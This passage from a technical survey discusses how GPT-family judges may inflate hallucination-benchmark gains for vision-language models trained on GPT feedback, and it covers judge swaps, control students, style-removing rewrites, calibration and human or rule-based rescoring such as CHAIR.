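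The estimate should be lower still because Silkie and OPA-DPO used GPT-4V as the labeller and GPT-4 as the judge, whereas the 5.2% and 23.6% both come from tests that used the same model as labeller and judge. The 8.9% figure, for a labeller and judge from the same model series, is a better match for SFT on full answers written by GPT-4V. For training on verdicts alone, the score would be about $5.2\% \times 8.9/23.6$, or 2%, if the effects of training method and relatedness multiply. Li and colleagues did not test that combination, so the 2% is only a rough indication.

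Images could raise the true figure, because a judge that sees them may reward a student for repeating the labeller's misreadings, and the text experiments had no images to misread. Style may count for more with a text-only judge, which has less evidence for rejecting a fluent false claim.

Two other results suggest small effects. *ConceptMix++* (2025) used feedback from a vision-language model to improve prompts for image generators, and GPT-4o scored the images. Feedback from InternVL3-8B, an unrelated model, raised scores almost as much as feedback from GPT-4o itself. But this procedure did not train a student, so no habits could build up over thousands of examples.

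In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) trained students on dental-hygiene coaching written by Claude Sonnet 5. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then scored each response separately against a rubric, which is closer to MMHal-Bench than choosing between two responses. If Claude favoured students for learning from Claude text, its scores should have risen relative to GPT's as the training set grew from 1,000 to 3,800 examples. No measure showed this in both students. On hallucinations, the student based on Granite-4.1-8B showed the opposite of what leakage predicts. Claude flagged them 23.5 percentage points less often than GPT did with the smaller training set, but only 6 points less often with the full one.

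The dental study is weak evidence that leakage is absent. Even its smallest training set had 1,000 examples, which may be enough to teach most of Claude's style, and it did not train a comparison student on another labeller's text. GPT-6.1 Sol was also an unusual judge, flagging 39% of the full-size Qwen student's responses for hallucination, while Claude flagged 19%.

### Why the score cannot be subtracted from a benchmark gain

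These figures can help someone decide which gains to check first. A gain from SFT on GPT-written answers deserves more suspicion than one from GPT rankings of the student's own responses. But a leakage score cannot be used to correct an MMHal-Bench result, because the two measure different things.

The leakage score comes from forced choices between two answers, while MMHal-Bench rates each answer from 0 to 6, and no fixed formula converts one scale into the other. Suppose two students both describe the kettle and the mugs correctly, and the judge would rate both answers 5. If it has to choose, it may pick the more GPT-like answer every time, even though that preference would add nothing to the rating. On another question, the same preference might lead the judge to accept a false claim, which would typically raise the rating by three points.

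The comparisons also leave out the base model. Inflation concerns the improvement from base model to student, whereas the leakage score compares two trained students. The score also combines the favouritism of two judges, and a GPT judge contributes only part of it.

The leakage score also does not measure what fraction of a gain is false. In the 60/40 example, GPT-4o gives its student a 10-point lead over an even split. If readers would be evenly divided, the whole lead is favouritism, yet the leakage score is 20%. Reducing the lead by 20% would still leave 8 points that do not reflect any difference in quality.

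## Swapping the judge while holding everything else fixed

The direct way to measure inflation is to have a related judge and an equally capable unrelated judge score the same answers, then subtract the unrelated judge's score from the related judge's. Most of the work is ensuring that only the judge changes.

### Running the swap

The evaluator generates the base model's and the student's answers once and stores them for every judge to score. If each judge scored newly generated answers, differences between the answers would look like differences between the judges. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited text-only cybersecurity benchmarks and found that one model scored 17.2% or 57.2% on the same questions, depending on its sampling settings.

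Both judges need the same prompt, reference answers and access to the image. If the original judge worked from text alone, the unrelated judge should too. To test the effect of image access as well, an evaluator can run both judges again with the image.

Next, the original judge scores the stored answers again, because its verdicts can change between runs. If a rerun changes 3 of 96 verdicts on the base model's answers and 3 of 96 on the student's, in random directions, the gain will typically move by about 2.5 percentage points. A gap of that size between two different judges would be no larger than the gap between two runs of the original judge. Averaging several runs of each judge reduces this noise.

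For a student trained on GPT labels, a Claude or Gemini model is the obvious choice of unrelated judge. The new judge should be about as accurate as the original on human-labelled answers of the same kind. Otherwise, real improvements that it misses will look like inflation in the original judge's scores.

Finally, the evaluator compares the gains measured by the two judges. This removes a constant difference in strictness, but it does not help if one judge spreads its scores more widely than the other. Koyama and colleagues could correct for that by standardizing each judge's scores across twelve models, but a base model and one or two students are too few for this correction.

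### Adding a control student

Two judges may still measure different gains for reasons unrelated to GPT labels. Preference training often changes how long answers are and how cautiously the model words them, whoever supplied the feedback, and one judge may reward those changes more than the other does. A control student helps separate this effect from that of the labels. It is trained from the same base model, in the same way and on the same images and prompts, but with feedback from people or from a model unrelated to either judge.

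If $S$ is the GPT-labelled student and $C$ the control, the estimate of inflation is

$$\hat{I} = \big(G^{S}_{\text{related}} - G^{S}_{\text{unrelated}}\big) - \big(G^{C}_{\text{related}} - G^{C}_{\text{unrelated}}\big)$$

The numbers in this table are invented. They add a control to the earlier example, in which a related judge measured a gain of 15 points and an unrelated judge measured a gain of 11.

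| Invented hallucination rates | Related judge | Unrelated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60% | 66% |
| GPT-labelled student | 45% | 55% |
| Control student | 50% | 58% |
| Gain of the GPT-labelled student | 15 points | 11 points |
| Gain of the control student | 10 points | 8 points |

The judges differ by 4 points on the GPT-labelled student's gain and by 2 points on the control's, so the estimated effect of circularity is the remaining 2 points. The control never learned from GPT feedback, so the GPT labels are unlikely to have caused the 2-point difference that appears for both students.

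If both students share the same base model, it cancels out of this estimate, so errors in judging it cannot distort the result. The related judge scores the GPT-labelled student 5 points above the control and the unrelated judge scores it 3 points above, so the difference is again 2 points. The base model's answers still need to be scored to show how much each student improved.

The choice of control can distort the estimate. If the control's labeller had learned from GPT text, as LLaVA-NeXT probably did, the control may pick up some of the same style, and the subtraction would remove part of the inflation it is supposed to measure. A control trained on human corrections avoids this, but it may write shorter answers than the GPT-labelled student. Any difference in how the judges score longer answers would then remain in the estimate. Comparing the two students' average answer lengths is an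 easy check for this.

### What unequal accuracy and ceilings do to the estimate

A judge with the same miss rate $m$ and false-alarm rate $f$ for every model reports a true gain multiplied by $k = 1-m-f$. Suppose neither judge favours anyone, and the students' true gains are $g_S$ and $g_C$. The estimate should be zero, but it comes out as

$$\hat{I} = (k_{\text{related}} - k_{\text{unrelated}})\,(g_S - g_C)$$

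In another invented example, $k$ is 0.9 for the related judge and 0.6 for the unrelated one, and the true gains are 20 points for the GPT-labelled student and 10 for the control. The measured gains are then 18 and 9 with the related judge, and 12 and 6 with the unrelated judge. The estimate is $(18-12)-(9-6) = 3$ points of inflation, none of which is real. If the unrelated judge were more accurate, the same arithmetic would give −3 and could cancel out 3 points of real inflation.

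The control removes this error completely only if both students improved by the same amount. Otherwise, the error is small only if the judges have similar values of $k$. When the true gains differ by 10 points, a difference of 0.1 in $k$ shifts the estimate by 1 point, which is tolerable for most purposes.

An evaluator with human labels can instead divide each reported gain by the judge's $k$. In the example, this recovers gains of 20 and 10 from both judges' figures. The evaluator should calculate $k$ from human labels on the base model's and the control's answers. If the labels were on the GPT-labelled student's answers, any judge bias toward that student would count as ordinary error, and the correction would remove the bias that the swap is meant to detect.

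Score ceilings can also distort estimates of inflation. Suppose a judge's preference for GPT-like writing would add one point to every answer on MMHal-Bench's scale of 0 to 6. If 70 of a student's 100 answers already score 6, only the other 30 can rise, so the mean rises by 0.3 instead of 1, and inflation looks smaller than the preference behind it. A lenient unrelated judge causes the opposite error. If it already gives the base model an average of 5.8, it cannot record a gain above 0.2, so real improvement that a stricter related judge detects will look like inflation. Harder questions reduce both errors.

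MMHal-Bench's small size may be a more serious obstacle than either. Suppose the two judges disagree on one in eight of each student's answers, and their disagreements on one student's answers are independent of those on the other's. The standard error of $\hat{I}$ over $n$ questions is then about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. With MMHal-Bench's 96 questions, the standard error is 5 percentage points and the 95% interval is about ±10 points. Narrowing the interval to ±3 points would take about 1,100 questions. A swap on MMHal-Bench alone can therefore reveal gross inflation, but it could not establish the 2 points in the invented table.

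### A hallucination benchmark regraded

*PVFH-Bench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports the published judge swap closest to this problem. The benchmark tests whether models describe objects that are missing from a photograph but resemble something in it. It has 258 photographs with four questions each. In the hardest setting, the question assumes that the missing object is present, and a sound answer rejects that assumption. For example, the question asks where the magazine is when the photograph shows only a newspaper.

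Qwen3.5-Flash judged the answers, and Qwen3.5-Plus scored highest. To check for favouritism, the team had GPT-5.4-mini regrade all ten models' answers under the same criteria. Qwen3.5-Plus stayed first, and its overall accuracy fell by only 0.78 points, from 86.82% to 86.05%. Seed-2.0-Lite, a ByteDance model, changed the most, losing 4.55 points.

Averaging the score changes by model family gives a rough test of whether the judge favours its own family. If the Qwen judge had favoured Qwen models, their scores should have fallen more than those of other models when GPT-5.4-mini replaced it as judge.

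| Family | Models | Average change, all questions | Average change, hardest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 3 | −0.4 points | −1.0 points |
| LLaMA | 2 | −0.1 points | −0.4 points |
| Gemma | 3 | −0.7 points | −1.4 points |
| Seed | 2 | −3.5 points | −9.7 points |

The Qwen models lost about as much as the LLaMA and Gemma models, so the swap shows no sign of family preference.

The Seed models' losses have a more ordinary explanation. When Wang and colleagues read the answers on which the judges disagreed, they found that Seed-2.0-Lite often rejected the false assumption and then answered anyway. Asked whether the cat is to the left or right of the kettle, it might reply that there is no cat, but that the folded towel is on the left. GPT-5.4-mini was stricter about these mixed answers than Qwen3.5-Flash, and in the hardest setting Seed-2.0-Lite's accuracy dropped from 68.60% to 54.26%,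 a difference of 37 of 258 answers.

Swapping the judge moved one model's score by 14 points because of a single writing habit, even though neither judge is known to be related to that model. If a student model had learned this habit from its labeller, an evaluator might well have mistaken the judges' different scoring rules for favouritism. The best protection is to read the answers on which the judges disagree, as Wang and colleagues did. A clearer rule for mixed answers in the shared prompt would also have helped.

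Changing the judge also left Qwen3.5-Plus answering questions it had helped to write, since it had chosen the confusable objects from which the team built them. A human audit found at least 95% of the sampled object labels valid, which makes gross errors unlikely. But Qwen3.5-Plus could still have an advantage on the benchmark that changing the judge would not reveal.

### Swaps on more checkable answers

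Judges agree more closely when they have less to decide. In the cybersecurity audit, GPT-5.4 was both the judge and one of the models tested, so Berriche and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 regrade the stored answers of the other nine models, including GPT-5.4. The two judges agreed on 99.6% of 437,508 verdicts. GPT-5.4 scored 0.22 points higher when it judged itself than when Claude judged it, the largest shift among the nine models.

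OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS also did better under GPT-5.4, by 0.20 points, while the other seven models did slightly worse on average. Family preference would produce this pattern, but the gap between the two groups is roughly 0.3 points, which is too small to change any practical conclusion.

The 99.6% agreement is weak evidence that judges would agree on open-ended image descriptions. The judge only had to find the model's final answer and compare it with an answer key, and about 85% of GPT-5.4's original verdicts were on multiple-choice questions, which leave little room to reward style. Claude's agreement with GPT-5.4 fell to 94.6% on the 1,733 cases where GPT-5.4 found no definite final answer. MMHal-Bench answers are even less definite, because a judge must decide whether each detail in a paragraph is true.

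*CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested computer-use agents that must resolve conflicting reports, often by checking a screenshot. Code graded about a third of the required checks, and a language model graded the rest, each against a narrow criterion. The model judged each check three times, and the majority verdict counted. All three verdicts agreed in 97.5% of cases, so a single verdict would have differed from the majority in about 0.8%.

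The team had Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 regrade the results, and Cohen's kappa was at least 0.90. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. If passes and failures were equally common, a kappa of 0.90 would mean judges disagreed on 5% of verdicts. That is well above 0.8%, so most of the disagreement would be a real difference between judges rather than random variation.

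The rankings of models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of at least 0.98. But one model could climb three places in a ranking of 15 and the correlation would still be about 0.98. A student's gain could also grow by several points without changing its rank. How much each model's score changes is therefore more useful for estimating inflation than how stable the ranking is.

### The swap that is missing

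Qian, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *MIA-Bench*, came close to an experiment that changes only the judge. Their benchmark pairs 400 images with detailed instructions, such as to describe a scene in exactly two sentences, and GPT-4o scores how well a model complies. They fine-tuned LLaVA-NeXT-13B on responses that GPT-4V had written to about 5,000 prompts, and its score from GPT-4o rose from 69.16 to 78.85.

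Swapping the judge should test this kind of gain, because the student copied text from one GPT model and another scored the student. Some of the improvement is probably real. Qian and colleagues checked 100 of GPT-4V's responses by hand and found that 90% followed every instruction, so the student had good examples to learn from.

They also had Claude 3 Opus act as judge, but only on its own answers and GPT-4o's. GPT-4o led Claude by 4.08 points when GPT-4o judged and by 3.95 when Claude did. The 0.13-point difference is far below the roughly 1% variation the team saw between runs. This suggests that neither judge favored its own answers much on these instructions, many of which set definite requirements such as a word limit. This comparison does not show how Claude would have scored the student.

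None of these swaps used an unrelated judge to score both a vision-language student trained on GPT feedback and the student's base model. Any estimate of how much such students' hallucination scores are inflated is therefore still extrapolated from text models.

The experiment would not be expensive, because Amirloo and colleagues have already trained students from one base model on VLFeedback's GPT-4V rankings and on RLHF-V's human corrections. This provides a GPT-labelled student and a reasonable control. Both of their judges were GPT models, so scoring the three models' 288 MMHal-Bench answers with an unrelated judge would supply the missing comparison. The two datasets differ in more than their labellers, since one ranks whole responses and the other corrects segments, and 96 questions would leave a wide margin of error. Even so, the experiment would be a more direct measurement than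 any of the judge swaps published for other kinds of task.

### Why a newer GPT judge is not an unrelated one

MMHal-Bench users have changed judges many times, usually because OpenAI retired a model. *SHIELD* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) replaced the original judge, gpt-4-0314, with "the latest version of GPT-4" because gpt-4-0314 was no longer current. The mean rating rose from 2.21 for LLaVA-1.5-7B to 2.65 for the paper's own method, and the hallucination rate fell from 70% to 61%. This gain is meaningful because the same new judge scored both models. But "latest" does not identify a version, so another team cannot confidently add its own method to the comparison. *Prefill-Time Intervention for Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* used GPT-5 as the judge instead.

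Both methods change how a model runs without training it, so neither has a labeller. The change of judge therefore affects only whether their scores are comparable with others. MIA-Bench shows how much a new version of the judge can matter. Qian and colleagues had four versions of GPT-4o score eight models, two of which appear here.

| Judge | GPT-4o's score | LLaVA-1.5-13B's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
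| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 90.97 | 68.39 | 22.58 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 89.94 | 66.05 | 23.89 |
| chatgpt-4o-latest | 89.69 | 66.78 | 22.91 |
| gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18 | 81.36 | 61.54 | 19.82 |

With the small version as the judge, GPT-4o's score was more than 8 points lower than with any of the others, while LLaVA's was about 4.5 to 7 points lower, so no fixed correction can convert scores from one judge to another. The ranking barely changed across the four versions, but that does little to help interpret a gain of 3 points.

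Other developers' models have the same problem. Zheng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OneDayAgent*, tested an AI agent on everyday tasks after losing access to the benchmark's official judge, Gemini 3 Pro Preview. They used its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which scored the same run 3.12 points lower than the original had. That difference is larger than their agent's 2.2-point lead over the runner-up. The stricter judge scored their agent, so its real lead may be larger. If the successor had been more lenient by the same amount, the change of judge alone could have produced the lead.

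Zheng and colleagues could at least measure the shift, because they had scores from both judges for one run. MMHal-Bench users can do the same by scoring a set of stored answers with both the old and new judges before the old one becomes unavailable. That set should include answers from both the base model and the student, since the shift may differ between them.

For a student trained on GPT-4V's feedback, replacing GPT-4 with GPT-5 as the judge also keeps the judge in the labeller's family. GPT-5 may well be more accurate, which is a good reason to use it. But if the gain is the same under both judges, they may share a bias toward what the student learned. If the gain is smaller under GPT-5, the cause could be more accurate image recognition, stricter application of the rubric or a weaker bias toward GPT-4V's style. Upgrading the judge doesn't separate these explanations, so the control-student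 comparison needs a judge from another family.

### Panels of judges

Averaging the scores of several judges reduces the influence of any one of them. If a GPT judge inflates a student's gain by 6 points and two unrelated judges do not inflate it, the average is inflated by 2 points. Under a majority vote, the GPT judge has no effect when the other two agree, but it decides every case in which they disagree.

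Koyama and colleagues built a panel called Pomms from the twelve models whose self-preference they had measured. They used an automatic search to select its members and a simple regression to weight their scores. They report that the panel reduced preference for particular models while maintaining performance. But it scored short captions, and its weights may not suit long answers or a student model whose training data none of its members wrote.

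To measure inflation, it is better to replace the single unrelated judge with a panel made up only of unrelated models, because a panel that includes a GPT model is still partly related to a GPT labeller. One member's odd rule about mixed answers, like the one that lost Seed-2.0-Lite 14 points, would then matter less.

The benefit of a majority vote depends on the judges making different mistakes. Suppose each of three judges misses 20% of hallucinated answers. If their misses are independent, a majority vote misses only about 10%. If all three miss the same answers, the vote still misses 20%. Now suppose every judge misses the same 10% of hallucinated answers and the remaining misses are independent. A vote of three judges would then miss about 13%, and adding more judges could not bring the figure below 10%.

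A panel also cannot correct a preference that all its members share, such as the one for informative answers that Zou and colleagues found in GPT, Gemini and Llama judges. Swapping any one of those judges for another could also fail to reveal the effect of that preference. Only labels from outside the panel, such as human labels, could reveal it.

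## Removing style from the labels and from the scored answers

Swapping the judge can show that two judges measure different gains, but not whether style is the reason. Removing style tests this more directly. Researchers can remove it before training, by building preference pairs whose two responses read alike, or before scoring, by rewriting the answers.

### Training pairs that differ mainly in accuracy

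The labelling method in *RLAIF-V* keeps the labeller's own text out of the training data and gives the labeller few chances to reward good phrasing. It has five steps:

1. The student answers the same prompt several times, with the same settings but different random seeds. All the candidates come from one model, so they tend to share its phrasing and layout.
2. A language model splits each answer into short factual claims, leaving out opinions and subjective statements.
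3. The language model turns each claim into a yes-or-no question, so "The kettle is red" becomes "Is the kettle red?"
4. The labeller looks at the image and answers each question. It rejects a claim if it finds "no" more probable than "yes", and the answer with fewer rejected claims becomes the preferred one.
5. The team drops pairs whose preferred answer is too short, until the preferred and rejected answers differ by less than one word on average.

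Suppose one sampled answer describes a red kettle and a sleeping cat, and another describes a blue kettle and the same cat. The labeller rejects two claims in the red-kettle answer and one in the blue-kettle answer, so the blue-kettle answer is preferred even if it is badly organised. After each round of training, the team samples new answers from the updated student so that the pairs reflect how it currently writes.

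Counting rejected claims can still teach the student to make fewer claims. An answer with two rejected claims out of ten loses to an answer with one out of four, although a smaller share of its claims was rejected. Matching the number of words does not prevent this, because a vague sentence can be as long as a specific one. The team tried using the share instead, but human agreement with the pairs was only 83.3%, compared with 96.7% for the count.

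The language model may also leave out hedged claims as subjective. If it leaves out "what appears to be a red kettle", the labeller never checks the colour, and the student may learn to hedge. Hedging gives the student no advantage if the language model rewrites the phrase as "The kettle is red".

### What the ablations found

To test same-model sampling, *RLAIF-V* replaced the preferred answers in the student's training pairs with human-corrected ones from the RLHF-V dataset. The student's response-level rate on Object HalBench rose from 10.1% with same-model pairs to 25.7% with the human-corrected answers. This rate is the share of captions that mention an absent object. Although the human-corrected answers were better, the paper suggests that they introduced shallow differences that the student learned instead of accuracy.

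This result is only indirect evidence about GPT style, because people wrote the corrections. Also, the original answers came from other models, whose mistakes differ from the student's, so a mismatch in content could explain part of the gap.

A separate experiment compared ways of collecting feedback. Its rates are not comparable with the 10.1% and 25.7%.

| Feedback | Human agreement with the pairs | Object HalBench rate after training |
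|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 96.7% | 20.6% |
| VLFeedback, labelled by GPT-4V | 92.3% | 37.9% |
| RLAIF-V with a smaller labeller | 90.0% | 33.0% |
| RLAIF-V, scoring whole answers | 66.7% | 53.1% |

Splitting answers into claims made the largest difference. When the labeller scored each answer as a whole, people agreed with only two-thirds of the resulting pairs.

The gap between 96.7% and 92.3% is less certain, because with 100 pairs from each dataset it could easily be due to chance. The measure is also lenient, since it counts a pair as correct if people find the preferred answer at least as good as the other. That may be partly why VLFeedback scores 92.3% here, when the VLFeedback paper reported 76% agreement between GPT-4V and people.

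The smaller labeller's pairs matched human judgment slightly less often than VLFeedback's, but the student trained on the smaller labeller's pairs hallucinated less. This fits the idea that students learn more from pairs in their own style, since VLFeedback's answers come from twelve models.

A team that wanted to keep a GPT labeller could use the same five steps and have the GPT model answer only the yes-or-no questions. The training data would then contain no GPT text and few traces of GPT's preferences. RLAIF-V does not compare the student's gains under related and unrelated judges, so it is unknown how much inflation this would remove.

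### How far GPT-4V's corrections are from the student's own writing

Lim and colleagues measured how unusual GPT-4V's text looks to a student. They took 200 image descriptions in which LLaVA-1.5-7B had hallucinated and obtained two corrected versions of each. GPT-4V wrote one version, and LLaVA wrote the other after a set of checking models had pointed out its errors. Both versions also added visual detail. The team then calculated a margin from the probabilities that LLaVA assigned to the texts:

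$$M = \frac{1}{L_c}\log \pi(y_c \mid x) - \frac{1}{L_o}\log \pi(y_o \mid x)$$

Here $y_c$ is the corrected description, $y_o$ is the original, and $L_c$ and $L_o$ are their lengths in tokens. A margin of −0.5 would mean that LLaVA assigns a typical token of the correction about 61% of the probability it assigns a typical token of the original, since $e^{-0.5} \approx 0.61$. LLaVA's own corrections had margins near zero, while GPT-4V's were clearly negative.

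The negative margins show that GPT-4V's corrections differ from what the student would write, so they give the student something to imitate. But style is only part of the difference. New facts also lower a text's probability, and a model usually assigns higher probability to its own writing than to another model's.

The margins also don't show that the student later adopts GPT-4V's style. After DPO on GPT-4V's corrections, the margins for those corrections were still not clearly positive. In the OPA-DPO study, too, DPO alone hardly raised the probability of GPT-4V's revisions.

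Lim and colleagues also trained LLaVA on 5,200 pairs of each kind. The share of its captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 51.4% to 38.4% with GPT-4V's corrections and to 12.2% with LLaVA's own. The comparison does not isolate style, because the two sets of corrections were also filtered differently. The team checked LLaVA's corrections with object detectors and two Qwen3-VL models and discarded those that kept failing, but the paper describes no such filter for GPT-4V's.

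A cleaner experiment would have the student reword GPT-4V's corrections without changing any facts, then train one student on each version. If inflation were lower for the student trained on the reworded text, style would be the likely cause.

### Rewriting the answers before scoring them

Most people who need to assess a published gain cannot retrain the student, but they can run a test on the stored answers of the base model and the student. A model unrelated to both the labeller and the judge rewrites all of these answers under the same instructions, for example to use plain prose and keep every claim. The rewriter should not be given the image, because it might then correct errors, or be told which model wrote each answer.

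The evaluator then checks that the rewriting changed no visual claim. A program or model can list the claims in each version, and the evaluator can look for claims that appear in only one. People should check a sample, including whether any claim became stronger or weaker. Finally, the original judge and an unrelated judge both score the rewritten answers.

| Invented gains | Related judge | Unrelated judge | Inflation |
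|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 15 points | 11 points | 4 points |
| Rewritten answers | 12 points | 10 points | 2 points |

In this example, half of the inflation depended on something the rewriter removed. The 3-point drop in the related judge's gain would by itself overstate the effect, because the unrelated judge's gain also fell by 1 point. Both judges may have rewarded the clarity of the student's original answers, or they may have shared a bias toward the student's style.

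Formatting is the easiest feature to remove, because a simple program can delete markdown (the markup for headings, bullet points and bold type) without changing the claims. Formatting can also distort a judge swap, because some judges favor it much more than others. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs of text answers with the same content, one in markdown and one in plain prose. Bias was measured as the share of pairs in which a judge chose markdown minus the share in which it chose prose. It was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, but only 0.10 for GPT-4o. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose markdown 57% of the time on average, compared with 53% for GPT-4o and between 73% and 97% for the other four judges.

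If GPT labels taught a student to use markdown, replacing GPT-4o with Gemini as the judge could raise the student's gain and hide real inflation. Soumik recommends putting all answers in the same format before judging them.

### When a rewritten answer loses a hedge

Suppose the photograph shows a blue kettle and the student writes, "What appears to be a red kettle stands on the stove next to two mugs." The judge treats the colour as a tentative guess and scores the answer 5 on MMHal-Bench (very informative, no hallucination). The rewriter shortens the sentence to "A red kettle stands on the stove next to two mugs." The judge now treats the colour as plainly contradicting the reference answer and scores it 2, which counts as a hallucination.

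A few such changes can make the test misleading. Say the judge originally finds hallucinations in 58 of the base model's 96 answers and 48 of the student's. If the rewriter drops a hedge from a false claim in six of the student's answers and in none of the base model's, the student's count rises to 54 and the gain shrinks from ten answers to four. An evaluator might attribute 60% of the gain to style, even though the gain shrank because the rewriter made the student's claims stronger.

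The student may have learned to hedge from its labeller, so rewriting the answers but keeping every hedge could leave the scores inflated. The solution is to rewrite both models' answers twice, once with the hedges and once without. The difference between the gains on the two versions shows how much of the improvement depends on hedging. People then have to decide whether "what appears to be a red kettle" should count as a hallucination.

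### How much rewriting reduced leakage in text models

In their preference leakage study, Li and colleagues had Qwen-3-8B rewrite the students' answers to remove one type of feature at a time while keeping the meaning. "Style" covered traits such as tone, sentence rhythm and punctuation, and "wording" covered the choice of synonyms and the order of phrases. The table gives the leakage score, which measures how much more two judges favour their own students than each other's.

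| Answers scored | GPT and Gemini | LLaMA and Gemini | GPT and LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.5% | 18.8% | 2.3% |
| Without style | 9.0% | 14.6% | 3.3% |
| Without format | 9.8% | 14.5% | 1.9% |
| Without wording | 11.2% | 18.2% | 2.4% |

For GPT and Gemini, removing style cut the score by almost half. GPT and LLaMA had little leakage to remove in the first place.

The three reductions for GPT and Gemini add up to 22.5 points, more than the original 17.5, so they must overlap. One likely reason is that Qwen rewrote the answers in all three versions and may have left its own style on them, whichever feature it was trying to remove. Having Qwen rewrite the answers without targeting any feature would have shown how much of the drop came from rewriting alone. Without that comparison, the differences between 9.0%, 9.8% and 11.2% are weak evidence of which feature matters most.

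Self-preference also persists when answers are rewritten in another style. Chen and colleagues, who proposed the DBG score, had the answers rewritten in a humorous style, which lowered the score from 8.4% to 5.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 2.0% to 1.2% for Qwen2.5-72B. A style they called "attractive" lowered the scores only to 7.2% and 1.4%. Between 60% and 86% of the measured self-preference remained, perhaps because the judges also favoured the content.

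### Why paraphrasing failed in a second test

Li and colleagues also compared ways of correcting a GPT-4 judge, using pairs of answers that people had already judged. The pairs included answers from models trained on GPT text, such as Vicuna and Alpaca. The study measured error bias, which is the rate at which GPT-4 wrongly chose the GPT-related answer minus the rate at which it wrongly rejected it. For example, if GPT-4 wrongly chose the GPT-related answer in 30 of the 100 pairs where people preferred the other answer, and wrongly rejected it in 12 of the 100 pairs where people preferred it, the error bias would be 18 points.

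The real figure was 17.8 without any correction and 18.7 with paraphrasing. The 0.9 difference is probably noise, so paraphrasing seems to have had no effect. Telling the judge to be impartial did not help either (18.3), but having it reason step by step helped a little (15.6).

Both results can be right because the tests measured different things. The leakage score compares two judges, so it misses any preference they share. Error bias includes such preferences because it compares one judge with people. If GPT-4 overvalued long or detailed answers, for example, paraphrasing would leave most of that bias in place.

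The tests also used different kinds of answers. In the leakage test, the students differed only in their labeller, so style could account for much of the difference between them. The human-labelled pairs came from existing collections, where answers can differ widely in content. It is also unclear which preference the second test measured. The main text describes pairs in which one answer came from a GPT-4 student, but according to an appendix, the other came from GPT-4 itself. If so, the error bias may reflect GPT-4's preference for its own writing over its student's.

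The choice of paraphraser may also matter. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) found that replacing words with synonyms reduced self-preference. The researchers then had the judge paraphrase its competitor's answer so that both answers would be in the judge's style. Self-preference rose, though they had expected it to fall further. They concluded that a judge can favour an answer either for its familiar style or for an opinion the judge shares. Making the styles alike may have left the judge to choose mainly by opinion. A GPT judge should therefore not paraphrase the answers it is about to score.

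### Calibrating the judge

Another approach corrects the judge's verdicts using human labels and leaves the answers unchanged. Contextual calibration estimates the judge's bias from labelled examples similar to the case being judged. In the same comparison, it reduced error bias from 17.8 to 7.3, far more than any other method. Applying one correction to every case raised error bias to 20.7.

Applying the same correction to every score can fail because bias varies between questions. If a judge favours the student by 20 points on long descriptions and by nothing on counting questions, subtracting 10 points everywhere leaves a 10-point bias towards the student on descriptions and creates a 10-point bias against it on counting.

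*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) extends this idea with multicalibration. The method takes the judge's stated confidence that one answer is better and a numerical representation of the two answers. It searches for groups of comparisons in which that confidence differs systematically from how often people agree, and corrects all the groups together. For example, if the judge is 70% confident in answers from its own model family but people prefer them only 60% of the time, the method lowers the judge's confidence for that group.

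In tests on text, the method reduced the error linked to the judge's model family by a median of about 46%. Accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points on average across five datasets. But the method handles only choices between two answers, so it would need adapting to MMHal-Bench's ratings. It also corrects statistical patterns without establishing that the judge's family caused them.

Both forms of calibration need human labels on answers like the student's, because labels on other models' answers may not reveal a bias towards this student. Calibration therefore makes more sense for a benchmark with thousands of questions, or for a judge a team will reuse on similar students, than for MMHal-Bench, where people can label every answer.

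### Visual errors that survive rewriting

Removing style does not correct visual errors that the labeller and the judge share. If the labeller mistakes a folded towel for a cat, it will answer "yes" when asked whether there is a cat on the windowsill, and RLAIF-V's method will accept the claim. Rewriting the answer cannot help either, because a faithful rewrite must keep the cat, and a judge that makes the same mistake will accept the claim in any style.

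The 2 points of inflation that remained in the invented rewriting example could therefore come from shared visual errors or from style that the rewriter failed to remove. To tell which, an evaluator can collect the rewritten answers that the related judge accepts and the unrelated judge rejects, then run the direct-question test for shared blind spots on the disputed details. If the labeller and the related judge give the same wrong answer about the towel, they share a visual error that rewording can't remove.

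## Rescoring with people and with rule-based measures

A person who looks at the photograph can catch a visual error that the labeller and the judge share. A program that compares the answer with human annotators' list of the objects in the photograph can also catch such errors, as long as no GPT model extracts the objects from the answer. Several papers report such measures alongside a GPT judge's scores, so readers can check some published gains without running new experiments.

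### What people label and what programs count

*RLHF-V* introduces MHumanEval, a human evaluation that combines the 96 MMHal-Bench questions, most of which need only a short answer, with 50 requests for detailed descriptions from Object HalBench. Annotators mark each hallucinated segment and its type. The main metric is the share of responses with at least one hallucination.

Rule-based measures mostly count objects. The best known is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which has two versions:

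$$\text{CHAIR}_S = \frac{\text{captions that mention an absent object}}{\text{all captions}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_I = \frac{\text{mentions of absent objects}}{\text{all object mentions}}$$

Object HalBench usually reports hallucination as a response-level rate and a mention-level rate. For descriptions, AMBER reports its own CHAIR score, which is the average share of mentioned objects that are absent from the image, and Cover, which is the share of annotated objects that the description mentions. A second part of AMBER has more than 14,000 yes/no questions.

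Suppose annotators listed a kettle, a stove, mugs, a windowsill and a towel in the kitchen photograph. The caption "A red kettle stands on the stove next to two mugs, while a cat sleeps on the windowsill" mentions five objects, one of which, the cat, is absent from the photograph. Its CHAIR score is 20% and its Cover is 80%. The kettle's wrong colour affects neither score. The caption "There is a kettle on the stove" gets a perfect CHAIR score of zero, but its Cover is 40%.

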